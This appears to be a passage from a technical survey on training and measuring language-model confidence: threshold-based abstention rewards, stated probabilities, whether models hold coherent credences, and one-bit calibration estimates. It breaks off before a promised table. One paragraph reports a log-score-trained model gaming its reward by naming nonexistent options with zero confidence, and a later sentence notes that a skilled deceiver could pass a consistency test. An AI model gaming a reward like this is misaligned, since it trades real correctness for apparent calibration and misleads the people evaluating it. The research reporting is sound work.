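### How the threshold dropped out of the reward

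In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the obvious method, which they call Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, stated the rule from Kalai and colleagues in the prompt, and applied the matching penalty. On competition mathematics problems, the trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct abstained about equally often at every t, and too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The team attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

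*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favors or discourages each response.

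Suppose a group contains four abstentions and four wrong answers. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the advantages are +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, but after dividing by the group's standard deviation the advantages are still +1 and −1. A group of four right answers and four abstentions likewise gives +1 for answering and −1 for abstaining at either threshold. A wrong answer should push the model toward abstaining t/(1 − t) times as strongly as a right answer pushes it toward answering, but in these groups the two pushes are always equal. The advantages depend on t only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't help.

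Their method, RLEC, subtracts the average but skips the division. In the first example the advantages are then ±0.5 at t = 0.5 and ±4.5 at t = 0.9. This restores the signal but lets questions with high thresholds dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards by (1 − t)^b. If the model is right with probability c, the expected reward for answering is

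(1 − t)^(b − 1) × (c − t),

which is positive exactly when c is above t, whatever b is. Over the course of training, b rises from 0 to 1, so at t = 0.9 the penalty falls from 9 to 0.9 and the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.1. When He and colleagues kept b at 1 throughout, the model failed to distinguish thresholds. With b at 0 it distinguished them early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

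### Results for thresholds in the prompt

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics and half requiring facts from supplied paragraphs. The thresholds ran from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.01. On eight test sets, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's average abstention from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering from about 68% to 81%. Changing the threshold barely affected their reproduction of Explicit Risk Thresholding or a model trained with a fixed penalty. RLEC reduced ability only slightly. With abstention ruled out, the smaller model got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% for one trained only to be correct.

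Behavior clearly changes with t, but an accuracy of 81% is too low for a threshold of 0.9. The team measured such failures by averaging how far accuracy fell below t over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. With all questions pooled, this average shortfall was 0.013 for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger one, but pooling hides large differences between subjects. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the larger model's shortfall was 0.368. A constant accuracy of about 9% would produce that figure, and the model got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything, so its abstentions there apparently did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. It scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

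The team ran a finer test on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, setting the threshold t at every hundredth up to 0.95 and sampling 1,024 responses per problem at each threshold. Abstention rose steadily with t, including between 0.90 and 0.95, a range not covered in training, and accuracy generally met or exceeded t. This is good evidence that the threshold controlled abstention within one subject, though the test went only slightly beyond the training range. The prompt had the same wording in training and testing. Other wordings need separate tests, because in Moon's trials a request for a brief reply removed nearly all the trained abstention. Moon and colleagues also trained each version only once.

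### Training a stated probability instead

A model can also learn to state a probability q that its answer is right, leaving a program to compare q with t. The two kinds of training are closely related. Let v be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and use the rewards with b = 1, so that answering scores v − t and abstaining scores 0. If the program releases the answer whenever q is at least t, the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

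∫₀^q (v − t) dt = qv − q²/2 = ½ × [v − (q − v)²].

The bracketed term is the reward for being right minus the Brier score. Training on this reward prepares the model for all thresholds at once, although no prompt states a threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a method called RLCR, and *RL-ARC* (2026) extends it to probabilities that the model states during its reasoning.

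When a model is rewarded for both correctness and calibration, some proper scoring rules can favor wrong answers. With the Brier score, a model that is right with probability c and reports c has an expected reward of c − c(1 − c) = c², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward is c + c log c + (1 − c) log(1 − c), which is about −0.30 at c = 0.2. The model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a probability of 0, for a reward of 0. This happened in a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where the model had to predict which of several options would come next. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always named an option that didn't exist and stated a probability of 0, so it was almost perfectly calibrated but never right. The model trained with the Brier score was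 right 34.4% of the time.

Wu and colleagues turned to the Brier reward after their first method failed. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, their model had a Brier score of 0.161, compared with 0.518 for the same model trained only for correctness, and was slightly more accurate. On SimpleQA, which is unrelated to the mathematics used in training, the Brier score fell from 0.762 before training to 0.341. They take this as proof that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The score did improve, but the model answered only 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so giving 6% confidence every time would have scored about 0.055.

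He and colleagues tested RLEC against an RLCR model, whose stated probability they compared with the threshold outside the model. At 4 billion parameters, RLCR had a larger pooled shortfall, 0.090 against 0.013. But they counted accuracy as zero wherever a model answered nothing, so a model that met every target up to 0.8 and never answered at 0.9 would have a shortfall of exactly 0.9/10 = 0.090. The RLCR model was therefore probably too cautious at the highest target rather than overconfident, and it earned more points overall than RLEC. At 30 billion parameters, RLEC earned more points, mainly because it lost fewer on questions about obscure facts. When both methods answered the same number of questions, their error rates were similar.

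This evidence suggests that training a model to apply a threshold improves its choice of cutoff more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The training also allows finer control than an external threshold, because the RLCR model stated confidence only in multiples of 0.1, and an external threshold cannot separate answers that all have a stated confidence of 0.8.

### Policy training against a separate scorer

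Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared both routes on short factual questions with Qwen3-14B. In reinforcement learning, they put thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompt, and they tested at 0.65 and 0.85. In a control version, the threshold in the prompt still varied, but the reward always used 0.75.

Raising the stated threshold t from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 percentage points in the version with matching rewards and by 2.2 points in the control, so making the reward depend on t did not visibly make the model more responsive to the threshold. The difference in score between the two versions was also uncertain, and its sign changed in one of three training runs. On a panel of 200 TriviaQA questions, the version with matching rewards was right on about 73% of its answers at t = 0.60 and 76% at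 t = 0.95, so its accuracy met only the lowest thresholds.

These results don't contradict those of He and colleagues. Like them, Terven's team didn't divide by the standard deviation, but they used the reward with b = 1, which also failed to separate thresholds in He and colleagues' experiment. Terven's team point out that when every response in a group is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the average removes the shift. Their runs were also small, with about 12,000 sampled responses each, compared with the 1.2 million implied by He and colleagues' settings.

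In the other approach, the original model answered every question and a separate step decided whether to release the answer. One version used P(True), calibrated on 500 labelled questions. The other trained a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, to predict whether a proposed answer was right.

| Test set | t | P(True): coverage | P(True): accuracy | Selector: coverage | Selector: accuracy |
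|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40% | 77% | 41% | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 2 of 2 right | 21% | 89% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21% | 37% | 15% | 54% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 0 of 1 right | 4% | 66% |

On TriviaQA, the selector's accuracy exceeded t at both thresholds. Recalibrating P(True) with the same training labels brought no gain, so the selector must have learned something about which answers to trust. Because a program does the comparison, thresholds and prompt wordings not seen in training pose no special difficulty. But accuracy fell well short of t on a different dataset, NQ-Open. Part of the shortfall may come from the grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. A human reviewer checked a sample of 150 responses and judged that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting those grades brought the selector's NQ-Open score close to that of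 always abstaining, but not clearly above it.

### Thresholds implied by costs

Yamin and colleagues trained models to act on their own stated probabilities when the prompt gives costs instead of a threshold. In one of their cases, a university adviser must decide whether to support a student who may drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the adviser should support the student when the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 0.09. With the costs reversed, the threshold is about 0.91.

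For each of 200 such cases, the team first asked the model for the probability five times, without mentioning costs, and averaged the replies. It then trained the model to repeat that average and choose the action it implied under the stated costs. If the average was 0.3, the target was "0.3, intervene" under the first pair of costs and "0.3, hold" under the second. The training used five pairs of costs and eight framings, including insurance, bets and a choice between a flat fee and a contingent one.

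Before training, six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 12 billion parameters contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of their decisions when they replied without reasoning. Training reduced these errors in every model, and the improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new framings. When training had excluded every framing of a similar kind, the trained models still erred in 16% to 43% of decisions. When the models could write out the calculation, the three strongest erred in less than 2% of decisions on familiar framings after training, but on unfamiliar kinds of framing three of the six did worse than before training. Training on short replies also made the stated probabilities less sensitive to the mention of costs, which shifted them by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise before training and by 0.02 to 0.12 afterwards.

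The models' decisions respond to the stated threshold, and this partly carries over to new wordings. All five cost ratios appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't test how the models handle thresholds they weren't trained on. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models were right often enough, because it measures whether their decisions agree with their own beliefs. For example, a model that gave every student a 95% chance of dropping out and always acted on that belief would be perfectly coherent but useless to the adviser.

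### Labels and queries

The last column counts the model calls needed to decide about one question at ten thresholds, leaving out repetitions.

| What training teaches | Labels | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty per model (Mohamadi and colleagues) | 80,000 puzzles with solutions | 10, to ten models |
| A threshold in the prompt (He and colleagues) | 30,000 questions with answers | 10 |
| A stated probability (Wu and colleagues) | About 17,000 problems with answers | 1 |
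| A selector (Terven and colleagues) | 2,500 questions with answers | 2, to answer and to score |
| Acting on a stated belief (Yamin and colleagues) | None, but five belief queries per training case | 10 |

A stated probability or a selector's score rules out reversals, as Moon's external threshold does, but ten separate replies from a model trained like RLEC could include some. He et al. report how average abstention changes with t and expressly don't assume that a single confidence underlies the model's decisions on each question. Anyone who wants to recover a credence from such a model by varying the threshold should first run Moon's monotonicity test on individual questions.

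## Whether one degree of belief lies behind a model's different answers

Eliciting a credence assumes that the model has one. In the Danube example, the Yes–No ratio was 70%, the written number was 85%, and the answer to the 80% question was no. These could be three noisy measurements of one degree of belief, or unrelated pieces of text that share only a subject. If they are unrelated, each method would still return a number, but asking more questions would not bring the numbers closer to a credence.

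### What it would take to have a credence

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who call a model 70% confident mean it literally. These researchers attribute confidence in claims about films or chemistry, so they can't only be talking about which word is likely to come next. Many also say they want models to be honest, not just usefully calibrated, and they worry that a model might achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if they think the model has a real degree of confidence to report.

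It is less clear that models have credences in this sense, meaning mental states that help to cause behavior. One argument is that credences would explain some of what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated environment from text commands. Researchers have also trained small networks, called probes, that use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a sentence it is processing is true. Keeling and Street accept that the activity therefore carries information about truth. But the activity might not be belief-like, since a desire whose strength happened to correlate with truth would allow the same predictions. It also might not come in degrees.

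Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street doubt that current methods detect them. A stated probability is one sample from the model's distribution over possible replies. The Yes–No ratio leaves out words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. If "yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, it isn't obvious how to combine them. These are good reasons not to identify a credence with any single output, but they are weaker objections to treating each output as a measurement with some error.

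Hofweber and colleagues ask which models are subject to norms of coherence. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational, because no such norm applies to it. The norms apply only to a system with beliefs, and a belief is defective if it is false. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states can serve their function by helping to predict the next word, even if they represent the world falsely. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful replies can turn these states into beliefs, because it selects them partly for their contribution to truth. On this view, three incoherent answers about rivers could be irrational in a chat assistant but not in the text predictor it was built from. The argument assumes that the internal states represent the world. It also depends on what the fine-tuning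 rewarded, since human raters may reward helpfulness or elegance as well as truth.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a model's internal representation as a belief. The representation should be accurate where we expect the model to be well informed, coherent across related claims, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. The last condition is needed because a probe may find an accurate representation that the model never uses.

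Interpretationists think a system can have beliefs without having any particular internal state. In the version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. An experiment can directly test how well such a hypothesis predicts a model's answers. Someone who thinks of credences as causes of behavior could accept that the predictions succeed and still deny that the model has credences.

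### Fitting one number to sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number per case could predict a model's answers to 16 questions about that case. They used nine models, ranging in ability from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the model judges from a patient's profile whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it predicts whether the average result of a social-science experiment was higher under one condition than another.

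Three of the questions ask how probable the claim is: one for a number, one for a choice among five ranges, and one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a yes or no decision. One of these is a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 combine four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%) with three framings. At 10%, the framings for the kidney patient are:

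- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs 9 times as much as screening a healthy patient.

Each implies a threshold of 10%, so someone who maximizes expected payoff would give the same answer to all three. Every prompt contains the whole case and asks the model to reason before answering.

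The statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, and assumes that the 16 answers are independent of one another once z is fixed. For yes or no question j,

log-odds of a yes = α_j + β_j × (log-odds of z), with β_j above 0.

A higher z therefore always makes a yes more likely. The cut-off for question j is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, which is where the log-odds of z equal −α_j/β_j. The probability that the model writes out equals z on average, so z is on the same scale as the stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder estimated α_j and β_j for each question on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

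Suppose a patient has a z of 0.15 and β is 3. If the cut-off for the 10% threshold question is exactly 0.10, the model will recommend screening 80% of the time. If the cut-off for the equivalent bet is 0.20, it will accept the bet only 26% of the time. The model would then usually recommend screening and usually decline the bet, even though both questions imply the same threshold. The same z predicts both answers, so the conflict between them doesn't show that the model lacks a single degree of belief.

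### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder measured success mainly by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases to which a model gave different answers, such as one patient it would screen and one it would not. Guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains for capable models and much lower for weak ones, and it generally rose with ability. Adding a second hidden number per case should have helped if models had one belief for betting and another for stating probabilities, but it brought no detectable improvement.

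In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For example, if the other answers together give a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability gives at least 0.86. For these models, asking 16 questions is hardly worth the effort. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the underlying number, which was also less useful.

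Concordance only tests whether the cases are in the right order. A model could rank every patient correctly and still apply every threshold wrongly, because each question has its own α and β. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted the curve described earlier, which takes the threshold from the prompt and uses the same α and β for all questions. They fitted it to two framings, or two domains, and predicted answers in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for weaker ones.

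This is strong evidence that one number can summarize a capable model's answers about a case. But z might describe the patient as much as the model, because the cases differ in how strong the evidence is. Any system that responds sensibly to the profile should give higher answers to all 16 questions for an elderly patient with diabetes. Also, a model that reasons before answering can write down a rough probability and compare it with the threshold, so it may be making a new but similar estimate for each question instead of drawing on one it already has.

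The experiment used no threshold above one third, so it doesn't show how these models would handle thresholds of 80% or 90%. It also used claims supplied in the prompt, whereas Moon's tests, in which small models largely ignored stated thresholds, used the models' own answers.

### Equivalent questions with different cut-offs

Smolin and Wilder compared the fitted cut-offs with the thresholds in the prompts for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most capable of the three, came closest to following the instructions. In weaker models, the cut-off also depended on the framing and was often higher for a bet than for an equivalent decision. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

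A displaced cut-off has two possible explanations, because z is on the scale of the stated probabilities. If a model told to act at 10% has a cut-off of 25%, it may be applying the threshold too strictly, or it may be stating probabilities that are too high. Overstated probabilities would move the cut-offs for all three framings equally, so differences between framings must come from how the model makes the decision, for example from something like risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities. Such a model might reliably treat one patient as more likely to be ill than another, but have no fixed answer to whether either patient's probability of illness is above 10%.

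### Credences that change with the reasoning

The same model can also reach different estimates for the same case, depending on the reasoning it writes. Smolin and Wilder tested this on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases in each domain. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then five stated probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in a case's stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This figure comes from only two models, neither among the strongest.

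Suppose the stated probabilities for one case have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half of the variance comes from the reasoning. Averaging 25 numbers that follow the same reasoning leaves a standard error of about 7 points, because they all share any error in that reasoning. The standard error falls to 2 points if the model reasons afresh for each number.

A further test measured how well answers about the same case predicted each other when they followed the same reasoning and when they followed different reasoning. They generally predicted each other better when they shared the reasoning, sometimes much better. The strength of the evidence can't explain this difference, because the case was the same in both comparisons. There may still be a simple explanation, since the reasoning might contain a phrase such as "fairly unlikely" that can influence every later answer.

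If a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning can differ between conversations, so a bisection search that starts a new conversation at each threshold may measure a slightly different credence each time. Asking about every threshold after the same piece of reasoning avoids this, but measures only the credence which that reasoning produces. To estimate what the model generally thinks, an experimenter should repeat the search, with new reasoning for each search, and average the results.

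### Studies that find beliefs and actions apart

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between beliefs and actions. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, they measured a model's confidence in a future event and then offered the model a bet on that event at odds taken from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A model that is 70% sure of an event should bet on it at a market probability of 50% and against it at 85%. No model chose the correct side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time.

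GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on a fair coin, so they could handle the format. But because both sides of a fair coin are equally probable, that test would not detect a model that always bets on the more likely outcome and ignores the price. Such a model would make many wrong bets on real events, even if it had the same belief when it stated its confidence and when it bet. The market odds were also new evidence. A sensible forecaster might move her credence toward them, which could justify a smaller bet but not normally a switch to the other side.

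Pal and colleagues' other experiments tested only whether behavior changed in the right direction with confidence. In one, the model could use a search tool if it was unsure of an answer, and in another, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models generally searched more and gave in to the user more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and in the search task it was close to zero for a few combinations of model and method. Better calibrated models were not clearly more consistent. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17 across seven models, which are too few to estimate it well.

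Pal and colleagues tested none of the models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, and most of the models they did test are less capable than the best ones there. They also used different prompts, and in some they asked only for a "T" or an "F". Either difference could explain why their results are worse.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that assumes nothing about the model's preferences. In one conversation they asked the model for the probability that a patient had an illness, and in another they asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has inferred about the patient, the decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for every patient in a group. If 40% of those it diagnoses as ill are ill, but only 20% of the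 others are, the decisions used information that the stated probability left out.

The team tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though mostly by small margins. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the illness by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the problem.

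A second test checked whether higher stated probabilities of illness shifted a model's decisions toward actions that are better if the patient is ill. The only clear failure was Llama on childhood fever, though in six other combinations of model and task the data could not establish a steady shift. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its choices are indistinguishable from those of a nearly rational agent whose credences are the stated probabilities, but a skilled deceiver could also pass.

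These failures are compatible with a single degree of belief that the model reports imprecisely. A model with credences of 0.28 for one patient and 0.32 for another may write "30%" for both and then diagnose only the second as ill, so its decisions contain information that the rounded probabilities lack. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test using z, the number inferred from all 16 answers, instead of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the extra information in a decision was below 5% on their relative measure. The test was somewhat lenient because the tested decision had already helped to determine z.

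A model's credences in several claims can also each be stable but inconsistent with one another. If a quarter of patients smoke, and a model puts the probability of disease at 50% for smokers and 10% for others, its probability for a patient whose smoking status isn't given should be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 20%. Yamin and colleagues found that models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this test.

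### Separating beliefs from costs

A decision depends on the penalty for each error as well as on how probable the illness is, so the penalties may explain a mismatch between a stated probability and a decision. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. An agent who minimizes the expected penalty should then diagnose illness above a probability of 0.5, rule it out below 0.1 and defer in between. Someone who sees only that the agent deferred can't tell whether the agent was unsure or deferred because the penalty for it was low.

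*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same models and tasks to estimate the costs that best explained each model's decisions, given its stated probabilities. These costs accounted for 61% to 82% of the decisions, while the costs that the models reported when asked directly accounted for only 24% to 58%. The comparison favors the estimated costs because they were fitted to the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which makes their decisions easy to match. The gap is still large, though, and it is between the decisions and the stated costs, so a model may act on the probability it states while being unable to describe how it weighs errors.

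However, beliefs and costs are hard to separate. When the prompt supplied the true probability of illness, models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The team predicted how much this information would improve the decisions if it changed only the model's belief, but the predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the predictions also used the costs estimated from the new decisions. Putting a probability in the prompt to control a model's belief may therefore also change its decision rule.

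### What the answer logits track

The Yes–No ratio depends only on the difference between the logits of the two replies. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked whether this difference tracks the evidence behind the model's choice or is only a preference score that happens to predict correct answers. They showed models pairs of shapes or patches and asked, for example, which patch had the higher contrast. They controlled how strongly each image favored one answer, and varied irrelevant details among images of equal difficulty.

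Their most demanding test concerns errors. Suppose the evidence behind a choice is the true strength of the image plus some noise. If an image favors the right-hand patch by 3 units, the model will err only if the noise is below −3. Such noise will seldom be far below −3, so the evidence for the wrong answer will usually be slight. If the image favors the right-hand patch by only 0.5, moderate noise can produce much stronger evidence for the wrong answer. As images become easier, the logit difference should therefore shrink on errors and grow on correct answers. A score that merely tends to be larger for correct answers need not follow this pattern.

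The pattern appeared in four models and in all but one of the combinations of model and visual task that the team analyzed. It also appeared when Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B judged which of two cities had more people, although Qwen got only 62% of these comparisons right. Comparing the lengths of two rivers is a similar task, so the pattern may also hold for a question like the one about the Danube. On questions about objects in blurred scenes, the logit difference still predicted correctness, but the pattern for errors did not appear. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the logits work differently on those questions or the researchers' account of the evidence doesn't fit the task.

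Even where the pattern holds, it shows only that a larger logit difference goes with stronger evidence, not that the ratio is the right probability. In a task comparing the sizes of two circles, Qwen was so biased against answering "below" that its fitted curve gave that answer only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were the same size. A ratio of one half would then correspond to quite strong evidence for "below".

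The study's abstention test shows a similar gap between how well the model ranks its answers by confidence and how well its confidence matches a stated probability. After judging contrast, the model could keep its answer or abstain, and the prompt told it to abstain unless it believed the answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct. It abstained on 88% of the images, although 91% of the answers it withheld were correct. The withheld answers were mostly those with the smallest logit differences. Kumaran and colleagues call this near-optimal, which is a fair description of which answers the model withheld, but it withheld far too many for a 60% threshold.

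### What an underlying probability can mean

The underlying probability behind a yes or no answer can be a token ratio, a stated number, or the value that best predicts many answers. The token ratio is specific to one prompt, and an experimenter can measure it almost exactly. The stated number comes from one reply, and usually from one piece of reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence and answer logits influence behavior separately, so the two can disagree even when both are measured correctly.

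The value that best predicts many of a model's answers comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a degree of belief, because it has to account for what the model does as well as what it writes. The worse it predicts those answers, the less reason there is to say the model has a belief at all. This is the value that matters to someone who wants to know whether a model will act on its estimates. A stated probability is a good, easy-to-obtain substitute with the strongest models, but with weaker ones users should check it against at least a few decisions in different framings.

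A belief can be coherent in this sense and still be badly calibrated. Suppose 10% of a group of patients have kidney disease, but a model treats each of them as having a probability of 30%. It writes "30%", recommends screening at a threshold of 20% but not at 33.3%, accepts a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1, and declines one that gains 2 or loses 1. A probability of 30% predicts all of these answers, but it is three times the actual rate. Smolin and Wilder's method would not detect the error, because it infers z from the model's answers without checking them against the diagnoses.

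## Measuring and correcting calibration with yes or no answers

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 kidney patients a 30% probability of disease, as in the last example, but only 10% of them are ill. An evaluator who knows the diagnoses can detect the error with one threshold question per patient. For each patient she draws a threshold at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and asks whether the probability of disease is at or above it. About 30% of the thresholds fall at or below 0.3, so she gets about 300 yes answers. From these she estimates the model's average credence at about 0.30, with a standard error of 0.015.

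Each answer is a very noisy measurement of the model's credence for one patient. If the credence is c, a random threshold produces a yes with probability c, so an answer counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no equals the credence on average. The noise mostly cancels out over a large group of patients.

This works only if the model applies the thresholds when it answers. A model that ignored them and always answered yes would look exactly like one with a credence of 1 in everything. Plaud and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the threshold with a bias on the answer token, so they measure the calibration of the Yes–No ratio rather than that of the probabilities a model would state.

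### Proper scores as sums of threshold losses

Comparing averages is a weak test, because a model that gave 10% to every patient would pass it without telling the sick from the healthy. A proper score is more demanding, and one threshold answer per claim is enough to estimate it too. The reason is a result that Mark Schervish published in 1989, which expresses proper scores such as the Brier score as weighted sums of losses at single thresholds. At threshold t, a no to a true claim loses 1 − t, a yes to a false claim loses t, and a right answer loses nothing. The score is then

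score = ∫₀¹ w(t) × (loss at t) dt,

where w(t) is the weight of each threshold. For the Brier score, w(t) is 2 everywhere. Take a credence of 0.8 in a true claim. At thresholds up to 0.8 the model says yes and loses nothing. Above 0.8 it says no, and the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0.8 to 1 is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the Brier score (0.8 − 1)². If the claim is false, the model loses t at every threshold up to 0.8, and the integral of 2t from 0 to 0.8 is 0.64, again the Brier score.

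The two losses are in the ratio t to 1 − t, as in the scoring scheme that makes t the right cutoff for answering. So the Brier score measures the loss from acting on a forecast at every possible threshold, with all thresholds weighted equally. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, weights each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)), so it depends much more on thresholds near 0 and 1.

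To estimate a Brier score, Plaud and colleagues draw one uniform random threshold t per claim and ask one question. They record 2(1 − t) for a wrong no, 2t for a wrong yes and 0 for a right answer, then average the records. For the true claim with a credence of 0.8, 80% of thresholds give a record of 0. The rest give records between 0 and 0.4 that average 0.2, so the overall average is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the claim's Brier score. The estimate is unbiased, but the random thresholds add at most 1/(3N) to its variance for N claims, whatever the credences are. With 1,000 claims, the added noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.018.

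The logarithmic score is harder to estimate because the extra variance has no such limit. If a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.001, most thresholds produce small records, but one just above 0.001 produces a record of nearly 1,000. Drawing thresholds near 0 and 1 more often, and dividing each record by how often its threshold is drawn, reduces the noise. For Qwen 2.5 7B, whose ratios are mostly close to 0 or 1, this cut the typical error on one question set from about 1.15 to 0.26. An error of 0.26 is still too large for most purposes, so the Brier score is better for a very confident model.

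### Calibration error from neighboring thresholds

A poor Brier score can come from bad calibration or from a lack of information about which claims are true. To separate the two, evaluators usually compute the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort claims into bins by probability and find the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of claims that are true. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin.

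With one answer per claim, the evaluator never learns which bin a claim belongs to. But the claims with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 are those that would get a yes at 0.6, minus those that would get a yes at 0.8. Plaud and colleagues estimate the two parts on separate samples:

1. Divide the scale into M equal bins, and split the claims at random into M groups. Ask each group about the lower end of one bin.
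2. For a given bin, take the group asked at its lower end. For each yes, record the truth value minus the bin's midpoint, and for each no, record 0. Average the records over the whole group.
3. Do the same for the group asked at the bin's upper end, using the same midpoint, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Add up the absolute values of these differences over all bins.

Suppose that among 1,000 claims asked at 0.6, 500 get a yes and 390 of those are true. With a midpoint of 0.7, the average record is (390 − 350)/1,000 = 0.04. Among another 1,000 claims asked at 0.8, 300 get a yes and 270 of those are true, for an average of (270 − 210)/1,000 = 0.06. The difference is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, and a negative difference indicates overconfidence. About 200 claims in every 1,000 lie in the bin between 0.6 and 0.8, and about 120 of those are true, which is 60% instead of 70%.

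Subtracting results from different samples is noisy, and taking absolute values stops the noise from canceling, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets an estimated calibration error above zero. Using more bins makes this worse, but using fewer makes each bin's midpoint a less accurate substitute for the hidden probabilities. Plaud and colleagues prove that with the best number of bins, the estimate's mean squared error is at most of order N^(−2/5), where N is the number of claims, compared with N^(−2/3) when the probabilities are visible. If errors shrink at exactly these rates, halving the typical error takes 32 times as many claims with one-bit answers and 8 times as many with visible probabilities. In simulations of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the error shrank at about the rate of the bound, though nobody has proved that a better one-bit method is impossible.

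The team tried the method on four open models, using 3,270 yes or no questions from BoolQ without their usual passages and 56,168 true or false questions made from the multiple-choice test MMLU. After their check on real queries found no mismatches, they simulated most of the threshold answers from the models' known ratios. The table compares the ECE computed from the full ratios with the typical error of the one-bit estimate.

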